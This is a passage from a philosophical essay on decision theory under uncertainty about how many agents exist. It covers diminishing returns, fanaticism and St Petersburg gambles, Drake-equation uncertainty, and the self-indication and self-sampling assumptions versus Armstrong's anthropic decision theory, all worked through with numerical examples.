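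We also can't always tell the two attitudes apart from someone's choices. Wilkinson discusses a choice between rescuing one person for certain and a 1-in-37 chance of rescuing 38, and observes that the sure rescue is better both with a square-root utility and with linear value and r(p) = p². In fact, these two methods give the same ranking of all gambles that yield n agents with probability p and otherwise none, because the first values such a gamble at p√n and the second at p²n, which is the square of p√n.

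This is consistent with their different equivalence ratios, 0.1 and 0.01, because the ratio measures value on each person's own scale. If a workshop makes 1,000 staples, both would trade a 1% chance of a hundred workshops for ten staples for certain. Ten staples are worth a tenth as much as a thousand to the person with the square-root objective, and a hundredth as much to the other.

Someone with square-root utility and someone with linear value and r(p) = p² both prefer three workshops for certain to an even chance of eight or none, but they can choose differently when the worst outcome is above zero. Suppose the options are 103 workshops for certain and an even chance of 108 or 100. The first person slightly prefers the gamble, because the square-root curve is almost straight over that range and the gamble's expected utility is 10.20, against 10.15 for the certain option. The second still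 prefers the certain option, because the gamble is worth only 100 + 0.25 × 8 = 102 workshops to them.

Another test for Dai's simulations is to keep the risk the same and vary only whether the worlds are identical. *Population ethics and the value of variety* suggests that we find it hard to care much more about a hundred identical copies of our universe than about one, but that a hundred equally good and interestingly different universes would be far more appealing. If someone would gamble to save a hundred different worlds but not a hundred identical ones, they can't be refusing the second gamble only because they dislike risk.

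The distinction also matters when we infer a utility curve from someone's choices. Suppose a woman turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she is. Buchak describes a result by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that if we explain this only by the concavity of her utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Hardly anyone would do that. Similarly, if we attributed all caution about small numbers of agents to diminishing returns, we could end up with an equivalence ratio for large numbers that is much too low.

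In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) questions whether Buchak's theory is a real alternative to expected utility. She argues that, on common assumptions about how agents plan and frame their decisions, they should evaluate whole courses of action over time, and that risk-weighted utility then recommends approximately the same choices as expected utility. In Armstrong's example, however, the returns diminish because of what the agent values, so the ratio stays below 1 even for someone with no special attitude to risk.

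### Other distributions of N

So far N has been either 0 or Ω, but an agent's real uncertainty is rarely limited to two values. The expected value of a total objective still depends only on the mean of N. An objective that requires at least one agent has expected value 1 − P(N = 0), which depends only on the chance that there are none. For other concave objectives, the expected value generally depends on the whole distribution of N.

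The mean and variance together don't determine the value under diminishing returns. A coin toss between two agents and none has the same mean as the hundred independently filled rooms from the first section, and almost the same variance (1 against 0.99). But under the square-root objective the coin toss is worth only 0.71, against 0.77 for the rooms, partly because it is more likely to leave no agents.

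Uncertainty about the number of agents lowers expected utility only slightly when the spread is small compared with the mean. On the square-root objective, an even chance of 90 or 110 agents is worth 9.987, compared with 10 for a certain 100. The loss is large when much of the probability is at or near zero and a few very high numbers account for most of the mean.

### The number of civilisations in the galaxy

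Estimates of how many civilisations exist have this shape. The usual method is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears and the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation. Many estimates come out high, yet we see no other civilisations, which is the Fermi paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor when some are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

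They illustrate this with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars, where the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors. If every factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion, so the expected number of civilisations is a hundred and the probability of none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the expected number is still a hundred, because each factor still averages 0.1, but the probability of none rises to 21%.

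Someone who wants as many civilisations as possible should be indifferent between these two states of knowledge. For someone who values the square root of the number of civilisations, the value falls from about 10 to about 5.8. For someone who only wants at least one civilisation to exist, the chance of that falls from near certainty to 79%.

For the real galaxy, Sandberg and colleagues replace each factor with a range of values. The widest range is for the origin of life, where their distribution has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Each combination of values gives an expected number of civilisations, M, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^(−M). The mean of M is 27 million, but its median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that M is below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. There is a 38% chance that M is below 10⁻¹⁰, in which case we are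 probably alone in the observable universe.

The value of this prospect depends heavily on the objective. On a total objective, it is worth as much as 27 million certain civilisations. If value is the square root of the number of civilisations, the ranges in the paper give an expected value of about 820, the same as about 670,000 certain civilisations. If all that matters is that at least one civilisation exists, the prospect is worth about half as much as one certain civilisation.

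The mean and the chance that we are alone also depend on different assumptions. In the paper, a civilisation can last up to ten billion years. Reducing that limit to one billion cuts the mean by almost nine-tenths, to about 3 million, but hardly changes the chance that we are alone, which depends mainly on the origin of life. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, M was still below 1 with probability 41%.

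The paper's second method relies less on its authors' judgement. It combines published estimates of each factor at random many times, which gives M a mean of 53 million, a median of 100 and a 30% chance of being below 1. Both methods give a mean in the tens of millions and a large chance that there is nobody else. However, M counts detectable civilisations, and only some of them might be working towards any particular objective.

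The paper also calculates how our failure to find anyone should change these estimates, and the importance of each kind of evidence depends on the objective. Suppose that astronomers examine 1,000 stars and find no civilisation. The mean of M drops from 27 million to 2.5 million, because the highest values are now much less likely, but the chance that we are alone rises only from 52% to 53%. Expected value therefore falls by about nine-tenths on a total objective, but hardly changes for someone who wants at least one other civilisation to exist.

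The pattern is reversed for a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight. On the paper's assumptions about how likely such civilisations are, the mean falls by less than a third, to 19 million, while the chance that we are alone rises to 66%.

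## What happens if the number of agents has no upper limit?

On a total objective, a probability p of more than n/p agents is better than n agents for certain, no matter how small p is. A one-in-a-billion chance of two billion workshops, for example, is worth two certain workshops, so it is better than one. If N has no upper limit, it can always be larger than n/p.

A total objective with no limit on N therefore leads to fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that we should accept it. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls nearly the same view recklessness, and finds serious problems with both holding and rejecting it.

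Diminishing returns alone don't prevent fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who maximises expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. On the square-root objective, a one-in-a-million chance of more than a trillion workshops beats one certain workshop. If value is the base-2 logarithm of 1 + N, the number of workshops needed is still finite, though it has more than 300,000 digits. Buchak's risk weighting doesn't prevent fanaticism either. With linear value and r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance of more than a trillion workshops again beats one certain workshop.

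### An infinite expected number

The endless lottery from earlier is the St Petersburg game with agents in place of money. We toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and if the first heads comes on toss k, N is 2^k.

| First heads on toss | Probability | N | Adds to E[N] | Adds to E[√N] | Adds to E[log₂ N] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
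| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum over all k | 1 | | infinite | 2.41 | 2 |

Suppose there is a probability of 2^(−k) that 2^k agents exist, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected square root of the number of agents is Σ 2^(−k/2) = 1/(√2 − 1), or about 2.41, which is the value of having about 5.8 agents for certain. The expected base-2 logarithm is Σ k × 2^(−k) = 2, the value of having four agents for certain. A total objective ranks this gamble above any finite number of agents for certain because the expected number is infinite, even though there is a 75% chance of four or fewer.

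Infinite expectations also hide differences that seem to matter. Adding one agent to every outcome clearly improves the gamble, but the expected number of agents is still infinite. The expected number is also infinite for someone who is almost sure there is exactly one agent but gives the St Petersburg distribution a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

If the number of agents, N, has no upper limit, its mean can be finite or infinite, depending on how quickly the probabilities fall as N grows. In the St Petersburg distribution, N = 2^k with probability 2^(−k) for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each doubling of N halves its probability, so every term adds 1 to the mean, which is therefore infinite. If each doubling instead cuts the probability to a third, so that N = 2^k has probability 2 × 3^(−k), the mean is 4. If N is k instead of 2^k, with the original probabilities, the mean is 2.

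We could also limit the number of tosses. If we stop after 40 and set N at 2^40 (about a trillion) when no heads has come up, the expected number of agents is 41. If we stop after 80, which limits N to about 10^24, the expected number is 81. Both expected numbers are modest, but they depend entirely on where we put the limit.

The expected logarithm is finite for this gamble but infinite for some others. If N = 2^(2^k), with the same probabilities as before, the possible numbers are 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion and so on. The base-2 logarithm of N is then 2^k, so each term again adds 1 and the expected logarithm is infinite. A similar gamble gives infinite expected utility for any utility function that has no upper limit. For each k, it assigns probability 2^(−k) to a number of agents whose utility is at least 2^k. Beckstead and Thomas trace this observation back at least to Karl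 Menger in 1934.

Expected utility is finite for every distribution of N only if utility is bounded. If value is N/(N + 1), which never reaches 1, the first gamble is worth 0.76, the same as about 3.2 agents for certain, and the second is worth 0.88, the same as about 7.7.

### An argument for fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas begin with someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further swap also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years, but the chance of getting them is less than one in 10^21.

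The argument has two premises. The first is that making a good outcome sufficiently better can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. The second is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The first premise implies that the devil can make every swap an improvement. Transitivity then implies that the last ticket is better than the first, and enough swaps will bring the probability as low as we like. The argument doesn't assume that we should maximise expected value, and it works equally well if the prizes are workshops instead of years of life.

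Beckstead and Thomas call theories that deny the first premise timid. To argue against timidity, they suppose that a thousand workshops will exist in a distant galaxy if a certain unlikely event happens, whatever we do. We can arrange for a quadrillion workshops here if the same event happens, or for a thousand here if a different event happens. The second event is a trillion times less likely than the first, and the two can't both happen. The first option seems obviously better, since it offers a trillion times as many workshops with a trillion times the probability.

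Without the distant workshops, almost everyone would readily choose the quadrillion. But if we also count the distant galaxy, choosing the thousand makes it very slightly more likely that at least a thousand workshops exist somewhere. For some numbers like these, a timid theory implies that no increase in the quadrillion payoff can make up for that slight difference, so the quadrillion is no better than the thousand.

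Many people still find the conclusion absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk at all. This weakens the objection, but also the argument for the conclusion, because the devil's later offers seem attractive only if we trust our intuitions about numbers we can't picture.

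### An argument against fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas also derive a contradiction from fanaticism, transitivity and two dominance principles. Under the first, A is at least as good as B if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens. Under the second, A is better than B if A is better than every possible outcome of B.

On a total objective, a 1/2 chance of 3 workshops is better than 1 workshop for certain. A 1/4 chance of 13 is better than 3 for certain, a 1/8 chance of 105 is better than 13, and a 1/16 chance of 1,681 is better than 105. Fanaticism guarantees that this list can continue forever. We can combine all these chances into one gamble, which gives 3 workshops with probability 1/2, 13 with probability 1/4, 105 with probability 1/8 and so on.

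The first dominance principle implies that the gamble is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of 13 workshops and otherwise none, which is better than 3 for certain. Likewise, its 1/8 chance of 105 makes it better than 13 for certain. The same reasoning applies to every outcome, so the gamble is better than each of its outcomes. The second principle then implies that the gamble is better than itself, which is impossible.

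A fanatic who gives up the second principle can lose money, as Kosonen explains in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025). Suppose she holds a St Petersburg gamble with one extra life in every case. Once she sees the result, which is finite, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh ordinary St Petersburg gamble. She can foresee this, so she pays $50 beforehand to rule out the exchange, even though she could have kept what she had for free.

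This example also undermines one of Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism. He shows that people who reject fanaticism can prefer a risky option while uncertain about the history of the ancient Indus Valley, even though they know they would stop preferring it whatever they learned about that history. He thinks this is deeply irrational, but Kosonen's fanatic does much the same thing. She prefers the gamble with the extra life now, knowing she will want to exchange it whatever its result.

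Fanatics can reply that all these cases need gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, and Kosonen regards it as an open question whether we can learn anything about finite cases from them. This reply is harder to use here because someone who puts no limit on N already has infinitely many possible numbers to consider, though she avoids trouble if the probabilities fall quickly enough as N grows.

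### What the alternatives cost

A bounded utility avoids both fanaticism and the contradiction. Someone whose objective already has a ceiling, such as wanting at least one colony of snow leopards to exist, gives up nothing by using one. The difficulties arise when we add a ceiling to an objective that didn't have one.

A difficulty with bounded utilities is that they can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that past life was wonderful too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It can therefore be better to help a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true than to help everyone alive only if it is false. Suppose that value is N/(N + 1), and there is a 99% chance that 10,000 workshops exist elsewhere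 and a 1% chance that none do. Adding 1,000 workshops only if the 10,000 exist has an expected value of about 0.000009, while adding one workshop only if none exist has an expected value of 0.005, over 500 times as much.

Wilkinson objects that a ceiling on value also makes choices depend on scale. If N workshops have value N/(N + 1), a 60% chance of ten workshops is better than one for certain, but a 60% chance of a thousand is worse than a hundred for certain. He thinks multiplying both numbers of workshops by a hundred shouldn't change the ranking if each workshop matters as much as the last. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since each further year of misery doesn't seem to matter less than the one before.

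A different approach is to treat very small probabilities as zero. If we ignore chances below one in a thousand, the St Petersburg gamble is worth about 9 agents on a total objective, or 19 if the threshold is one in a million. The threshold is hard to justify, and the simplest version of the rule fails when the probability is spread over many unlikely outcomes. If N is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10,000, each number has a probability of one in 10,000, and with a threshold of one in a thousand we would ignore them all.

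Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the distribution, which are still used to break ties. But under the repaired rule, one workshop with a probability just above the threshold ranks above 10^80 workshops with a probability just below it.

Bradley Monton defends ignoring small probabilities on the grounds that we live only once and may never see a long shot succeed. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless agents, so long shots do succeed for some of them. This answer works if the agents' gambles are independent. Uncertainty about the number of agents, N, is different because all the agents in a world share the same N, so if N is small, no other agent's gain offsets the loss.

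We could also require only that people respect stochastic dominance, and leave every other choice to their attitude to risk. They must then prefer the St Petersburg gamble to a guaranteed two agents, since it never gives fewer than two and may give more, but they may prefer a guaranteed three agents to the gamble.

However, as in Wilkinson's argument about independent backgrounds, enough uncertainty about the rest of the world can bring back the risky verdicts. Using a construction that Kosonen describes, suppose we can have either one workshop for certain or a 1% chance of 101. If the gamble would pay off, no workshops exist elsewhere. Otherwise, the number elsewhere is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. With the certain workshop, the world total is 1 with probability 1% and each number from 2 to 101 with probability 0.99%. With the gamble, the total is 101 with probability 1%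 and each number from 1 to 100 with probability 0.99%. The gamble only moves a probability of 0.01% from a total of 1 to a total of 101, so it is better by stochastic dominance.

The same construction works for smaller probabilities, but it requires a wider spread of numbers elsewhere. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's argument that our real uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough to favour many gambles with chances as low as one in a billion. The dominance view therefore permits caution in principle but may rule out much of it in practice. It also makes our choices depend on our beliefs about distant planets.

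No alternative gives opponents of fanaticism everything they want. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the full set of intuitions against fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences don't run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle, and that any outcome could be better or worse. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a middle position on which rational people may differ considerably in how much weight they give to long shots, but neither extreme is fully acceptable. A blog post, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), responds to Beckstead and Thomas by denying that we must follow a formal theory when values are huge. That is a reasonable answer to the devil, but it doesn't give someone who has to estimate N a rule for deciding which numbers are too big.

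### Why Armstrong assumed a finite number

So far N has been finite in every case, even when its mean was infinite, but the universe may contain infinitely many agents. If there are infinitely many rooms, a world with a workshop in every room seems better than one with a workshop in every second room. Both contain infinitely many workshops, so comparing totals doesn't rank one above the other. This problem led Armstrong to assume finitely many rooms, although he thought the real universe was probably infinite.

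For a fanatic, even a small chance of infinitely many agents outweighs any finite number. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given transitivity and their first dominance principle, any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any guaranteed finite payoff. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* adds that we can never be completely sure that infinite value is out of reach, and that it would be suspiciously convenient if all our options had exactly the same chance of reaching it. In practice, a fanatic would have to spend her time looking for tiny differences between those chances.

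Armstrong's assumption rules out infinite worlds, and if the number of rooms is fixed, E[N] can't exceed it. But his agents may not know how many rooms there are. In that case, E[N] can be infinite even if every possible number of rooms is finite, as with a St Petersburg distribution.

An infinite mean can also prevent us from updating our beliefs about how many agents exist. The self-indication assumption, one rule for updating on one's own existence, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains, then divides by the sum of the results so that the new probabilities add up to 1. That sum is E[N] if the agents are the observers. In the St Petersburg distribution, every hypothesis gets a weight of 2^(−k) × 2^k = 1, so the sum is infinite and the rule gives no new probabilities. A bounded utility doesn't solve this problem, because we need probabilities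 to calculate any expected value.

Limiting the number of tosses gives an answer, but it again depends on the limit. Before the weighting, the chance of fewer than a thousand agents is 99.8%. After the weighting, it is 9/41 (22%) with a limit of 40 tosses and 9/81 (11%) with a limit of 80. The chance falls towards zero as the limit rises.

An agent who weights the possibilities by the number of observers in each can go from a finite expected number of agents to an infinite one. In the distribution where each doubling cuts the probability to a third, E[N] is 4, so the weighted probabilities can be normalized. The new probability of 2^k agents is ½ × (2/3)^k, and these probabilities add up to 1. But the new expected number is the sum of ½ × (4/3)^k, which is infinite because its terms keep growing.

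## What does an agent's own existence tell it about how many others exist?

The self-indication assumption is one rule for learning from one's own existence, and a rival rule can give a very different answer. To compare them, we need a gamble whose outcome isn't settled just by finding oneself in a workshop. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hundred people run workshops in separate rooms (the populous world), and that otherwise only one person does (the small world). The rooms look the same from inside. What should a woman who wakes up in one of them believe about how many others there are?

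### Two rules for the same evidence

Under the **self-indication assumption** (SIA), she reasons as if a lottery had picked her from all the observers who might exist, given what she knows. Each world's weight is its probability times the number of observers like her, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the populous world and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the small one, so

P(populous) = 1 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.503.

Her own existence has therefore raised the probability from 1% to about 50%.

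Under the **self-sampling assumption** (SSA), she starts with an outsider's probabilities for the worlds she could be in. Within each world, she reasons as if she had been picked at random from the observers who actually exist there. Both worlds contain someone in her position, so the probability of the populous world stays at 1%. If she is in that world, she is equally likely to be in any of the hundred rooms.

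Long-run frequencies don't settle the matter. If the same situation arose 10,000 times, there would be about 100 populous worlds with 10,000 workshop owners in total, and 9,900 small worlds with 9,900 owners. About half of all owners would live in populous worlds, but only 1% of the worlds would be populous. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that the idea of a frequency doesn't determine whether to count owners or worlds.

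The case for SSA is that somebody was going to wake up in a room whatever happened, so waking up in one isn't evidence for either world. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is the better rule. One argument he finds compelling comes from Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius, and we can adapt it to the workshops. Suppose that all hundred rooms are occupied in both worlds, but that in the small world a bell rings in 99 of them. Before she listens for the bell, the woman has no reason to change the 1% probability she gives the populous world. Silence is certain in the populous world and has a probability of 1/100 in the small one, so if she hears nothing, the weights are 0.01 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The probability of the populous world rises to about 50%, as under SIA. It would be odd if the answer were completely different when the other 99 people don't exist, instead of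 existing and hearing a bell. A defender of SSA has to say that this does make a difference, because SSA treats her as chosen at random from only the people who actually exist.

SSA also requires a reference class, the group of observers from which the imaginary lottery picks. Suppose this group includes not only workshop owners, as it has so far, but also 1,000 farmers who exist in both worlds. Owners then make up 100 of the 1,100 observers in the populous world but only 1 of 1,001 in the small one, so discovering that she is an owner raises the probability of the populous world to about 48%. The larger the reference class, the closer SSA gets to SIA in cases like this, and it is hard to say where the class should end.

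The rules also disagree if she learns that she is in room 1, which has an owner in both worlds. Under SIA, each world now contains one person who could be her, so the probability of the populous world returns to 1%. Under SSA, with only owners in the reference class, she had a 1/100 chance of being in room 1 in the populous world and was certain to be there in the small one. Multiplying these chances by the prior probabilities gives weights of 0.0001 and 0.99, so the probability of the populous world falls to about 0.01%. The Doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to humanity. We know roughly how many humans came before us, and under SSA our position is more probable if few come after us, so humanity is likely to die out sooner than the other evidence suggests, but this effect disappears under SIA.

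### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Armstrong's alternative, **anthropic decision theory** (ADT), lets the woman decide without choosing between the two rules. She takes the outsider's probabilities, works out what would happen if all her copies followed a given policy, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

He illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. When she wakes, the probability of tails is 2/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

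Armstrong considers which price Beauty would want her later selves to accept if she could decide on Sunday. If she has a total utility, she adds up the results of both awakenings, and buying has an expected value of

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − (3/2)x,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she averages over her awakenings instead, the expected value is

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

and she should buy only below 50p. Total utilitarians therefore act as if they were using SIA, and average utilitarians act as if they were using SSA, although neither has changed any probability since Sunday.

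In the workshop case, nobody exists beforehand to make a plan. Armstrong answers that a problem's origin shouldn't matter if the agents, options, probabilities and consequences are the same. The owners should therefore choose as if they were all copies of one person who could have planned for them. Suppose each can pay x for a coupon that pays 1 in the populous world. A total utilitarian's expected gain is 0.01 × 100 × (1 − x) − 0.99x = 1 − 1.99x, so she buys if x is below about 0.503, which is again the SIA probability. An average utilitarian's expected gain is 0.01 − x, so she buys if x is below 0.01, the SSA probability.

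The result for average utilitarians depends on whom they include in the average. If Beauty's average also covers one other person, her highest price for the coupon rises from £0.50 to about £0.57. With ten others it is about £0.65, and with very many it approaches £2/3. Armstrong points out the parallel with SSA, where enlarging the reference class changes the probabilities in much the same way. (The next section covers how the population elsewhere affects average utilitarians.)

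The most a selfish agent will pay for the coupon depends on how she values worlds without her. In one version by Armstrong, heads creates either Beauty or an otherwise identical woman, Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. If Beauty cares only about herself and is indifferent to worlds without her, the coupon is worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2 to her, so she pays up to £2/3. If she instead identifies with whichever woman exists after heads, it is worth −x/2 + (1 − x)/2, so she pays only up to £1/2.

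Armstrong extends ADT to agents who aren't identical by using self-confirming linkings, which are claims about how two agents' choices are related that come true if both agents believe them. For identical copies, "we will choose the same" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" isn't, because copies who believe it will still choose alike. An ADT agent acts on such a linking with any agent that would do the same. Armstrong claims only that agents can gain by following this decision theory, not that it is ideal, and he leaves open how agents with different interests should divide the gains.

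ADT also works in some cases where SIA fails, such as the endless lottery over N. ADT uses only the original probabilities, so an agent with a bounded utility can still compare her options.

### Where diminishing returns fall

Armstrong assumes throughout that utility is linear in money, but we can use the same method for diminishing returns. Let ε be the outsider's probability for the populous world, which has Ω agents. Each agent names one of the two worlds and, if she is right, produces one unit of what they all want. If everyone names the populous world, the expected utility is εu(Ω), and if everyone names the small world, it is (1 − ε)u(1), with u(0) = 0 as before.

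An agent who cared only about her own unit, and who gave the populous world probability p, would compare p with 1 − p. The two comparisons have the same ratio when

p = εu(Ω) / (εu(Ω) + (1 − ε)u(1)).

We can call p the as-if probability. Under a total utility, p is 0.01 × 100 / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99), or about 50%. Under a square-root utility, p is 0.01 × 10 / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99), or about 9%. If it only matters that at least one unit exists, p is 1%.

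| Value of N units | Equivalence ratio at Ω = 100 | As-if probability of the populous world |
|---|---|---|
| N (linear) | 1 | 50% |
| 1 − exp(−N/1000) | 0.95 | 49% |
| √N | 0.1 | 9% |
| log(1 + N) | 0.067 | 6% |
| 1 if at least one unit exists, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 1% |

SIA multiplies the outsider's odds by Ω, whereas ADT multiplies them by u(Ω)/u(1), which is Ω times the equivalence ratio. The as-if odds are therefore the SIA odds multiplied by the equivalence ratio. With diminishing returns, this ratio lies between 1/Ω and 1, so the agents' behaviour lies between SSA-like and SIA-like. A utility function that is nearly linear up to a hundred units leads to almost the same choices as SIA.

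This interpretation holds only when each prize is one unit. Under the logarithmic objective, the as-if probability is 6% for prizes of one unit, but 1.7% if each correct answer produces a thousand units and about 50% if it produces a ten-thousandth of a unit. A real probability wouldn't depend on the size of the prize. If the as-if probability of 9% were a real probability, a prize of about ten units for naming the populous world would balance one unit for naming the small one. Under the square-root objective it takes 98 units, because the larger prizes also have diminishing returns.

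The calculation also assumes that all the agents name the same world. With diminishing returns, they may do better by choosing at random. Suppose the prior chance of the populous world is 5% and value is the square root of the number of units. If everyone names the small world, the expected value is 0.95, and if everyone names the populous world, it is 0.5. If each agent instead names the populous world with 7% probability, the expected value is about 1.01. In the populous world, about seven of the hundred agents are then right, and the first few units are the most valuable. Agents with a total utility can't gain by randomizing, because their expected value from it is a weighted average of the expected values of everyone naming one world or the other.

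### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well. On the first, the universe contains a trillion observers, and on the second, a trillion trillion trillion. Before the physicists can run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher announces that the second theory is almost certainly true because it implies a trillion trillion times as many observers. He will bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and even strong experimental evidence against it would barely lower his confidence.

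Armstrong points out that the total number of observers isn't enough to produce this result. If there is exactly one such philosopher in either universe, the larger one has a trillion trillion times as many observers he could be, but his chance of being the philosopher among them is smaller by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. The bet therefore depends on the number of philosophers in his position, and Armstrong takes the simple case of one in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger.

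Under ADT, a philosopher with a total utility still accepts the bet. If he is in the larger universe, a trillion trillion others win along with him, so the total payoff is enormous. He needn't believe that the larger universe is more likely. The post *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* describes him as "not presumptuous, but gambling for high rewards" and concludes that no paradox seems to remain.

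But this explanation replaces a problem about belief with a problem about fanaticism, the willingness to bet on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Even if the physicists found strong evidence for the smaller universe, the philosopher would keep making that bet. Armstrong concedes that this is as counterintuitive as maximising expected utility with huge payoffs and tiny probabilities, which anyone who rejects fanaticism will find a large concession.

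Diminishing returns help only if they are strong enough. With one-unit prizes and equally likely universes, a philosopher with the square-root objective still acts as if the odds were a trillion to one in favor of the larger universe, so he would favor it even given evidence of a million to one against it. The odds fall to about 80 to 1 if value is the base-2 logarithm of 1 + N, and to 2 to 1 if value is N/(N + 1).

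Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds, because he gains nothing from the other philosophers' winnings. This is true only if he identifies with whichever philosopher exists in the smaller universe. Armstrong's own result about Beauty and Snow White implies that a philosopher who cares about one particular person, and not about universes where that person never exists, would bet at the SIA odds.

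Carlsmith instead suggests that we should consider believing the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. He admits it is strange to favour a scientific theory merely because it implies that more people like us exist. But he thinks that SSA leads to worse problems, and that the philosopher's conclusion follows from reasoning that seems right in simpler cases, such as the one with the bell.

### Counting the copies twice

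An agent can use the number of copies to adjust her probabilities or the stakes, but adjusting both is a mistake. Suppose a workshop owner with a total utility uses SIA to raise the probability of the populous world from 1% to 50%. She then assumes her copies will choose as she does, and counts all hundred prizes as results of her choice. She compares 0.503 × 100 = 50.3 with 0.497 × 1, and so acts as if the populous world were 99% likely. She gets 99% because she has multiplied by Ω twice: 0.01 × 100 × 100 = 100, and 100/(100 + 0.99) is about 99%.

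This makes her do worse by her own standards. If the owners can buy coupons for 0.9 each that pay 1 in the populous world, she and all her copies will buy one. Their expected total gain is 0.01 × 100 × 0.1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or about −0.79, so anyone planning for them beforehand would have told them to refuse.

Carlsmith describes the same effect in the Sleeping Beauty problem. If Beauty uses SIA and also counts both awakenings after tails, she acts as if heads had a probability of 1/5, instead of 1/3 or 1/2. She demands a $40 gain on heads to accept a $10 loss on tails, although $20 would be enough to break even over the whole experiment.

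With a total utility, she can avoid the error by keeping the outsider's probabilities and counting all the copies' winnings, or by using SIA and counting only her own. This is why Armstrong says that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. But using SSA doesn't always prevent the error. If the reference class includes the 1,000 farmers, SSA already gives the populous world a probability of 48%, and an owner who then counts all hundred prizes makes nearly the same mistake.

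With diminishing returns, the two methods that are correct for a total utility disagree. Suppose an owner with the square-root objective uses SIA and considers only what her own unit adds, which depends on what the other owners do. If the others name the populous world, her unit adds only about 0.05 there, so she acts as if that world had a probability of about 5%. If they name the small world, hers is the only unit produced in the populous world, and she acts as if the populous world had a probability of 50%. Choosing a policy for everyone gives 9%, which matches neither figure.

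### Does this confuse values with beliefs?

In the comments on *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, one reader objects that ADT mixes anthropics with morality and says we should solve the two problems separately. We can model a belief as a bet, but that doesn't show that the belief is a bet. Another reader points out that the Doomsday argument doesn't refer to average or total utility. Someone might bet on early extinction because of how she values the winnings, without believing that extinction is any more likely.

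Armstrong replies that he doesn't think anthropic probabilities mean anything on their own. Ordinarily, a probability describes what an agent expects to see, and we can make this precise by penalizing wrong predictions. When there are copies of the agent, we have to decide whether to add up their penalties, which gives SIA, or average them, which gives SSA.

We can check this in the workshop case. Suppose each owner states a probability q for the populous world, and pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if she is in it and q² if she isn't. The expected total penalty is

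0.01 × 100 × (1 − q)² + 0.99 × q²,

which is lowest at q = 1/1.99, or about 50%. The expected average penalty is 0.01 × (1 − q)² + 0.99 × q², which is lowest at q = 0.01. The same person can therefore be perfectly calibrated at 50% or at 1%, depending on how we score her copies.

Another commenter defends ADT because every decision theory needs values as an input. In his example, agent A guesses the result of a coin toss. A gets $100 for correctly guessing heads, but if A correctly guesses tails, two other people get $100 each. What A should guess depends on how much A cares about them, even though the example involves no copies and nothing anthropic. This is a good defence of ADT as a way to make decisions, but it doesn't show that there is nothing else to know.

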